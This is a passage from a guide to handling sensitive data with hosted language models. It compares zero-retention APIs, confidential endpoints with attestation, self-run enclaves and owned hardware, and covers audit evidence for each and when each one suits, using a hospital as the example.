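Banks seem willing to accept arrangements that don't put the model in an enclave. Anthropic worked with a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks. One bank told the company that keeping the logs in the bank's own environment, under its own keys, would let it "meet our obligations to customers, employees, and regulators". The quotation comes from a product announcement, so another bank should ask its own regulator before relying on it.

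Other companies have decided that a provider's promise isn't enough for their most sensitive work. Kerner, citing press reports, writes that Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton restricted their use of Anthropic's models after Anthropic changed its retention policy. Nvidia moved sensitive work to its own models, and Booz Allen barred the use of Anthropic's models for proprietary cybersecurity work.

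For an auditor, the main difference between the options is how much of the evidence the provider controls. With an ordinary API, the hospital can show the contract, its account settings and the provider's audit reports. Anthropic says it logs every time a reviewer opens retained content, and that reviewers can't alter the log. The log is useful evidence about employees, but Anthropic runs both the log and the servers.

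With a confidential endpoint, the hospital can save the attestation and any receipt for each request. An auditor can check Phala's receipts against the gateway's attestation to confirm which software handled a given summary. Kerner notes that it isn't entirely clear whether Cohere's service verifies the machine once at startup or for every request, so an auditor should ask what each saved attestation covers.

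A team that runs its own enclave can provide the same evidence about itself, and can also give the auditor its source code and release records. A team that runs its own hardware without an enclave can't offer outsiders that evidence, but it can show who had access to the machines, which may be all an internal audit needs.

### When each option makes sense

An ordinary API with zero data retention suits a team that needs one of the strongest closed models and can legally let the provider process readable text. The team should confirm that the retention terms cover the exact model it plans to use, and decide what it will do if the provider withdraws those terms.

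A rented confidential endpoint is probably the best choice for the hospital in this example, because the hospital's traffic is light, its notes are sensitive, and summarizing them doesn't obviously require the strongest model. The hospital has to run the attestation check on every connection and refuse to send notes when the check fails.

Running an enclave on cloud GPUs makes sense for a team that has steady traffic and needs to control the software, for example because it has trained a model on private data or its clients demand proof that its own staff can't read their data. The team needs enough engineers to patch and approve releases at any hour. If its GPUs would be idle most of the day, a rented endpoint will almost certainly cost less.

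Buying hardware is reasonable for an organization that already runs a data center, can keep the GPUs busy for years, and can't let any outside company hold its data. It is also the safest choice for an organization that worries about physical attacks by a cloud company, as long as an open-weight model is good enough and the organization trusts the people with access to its server room.
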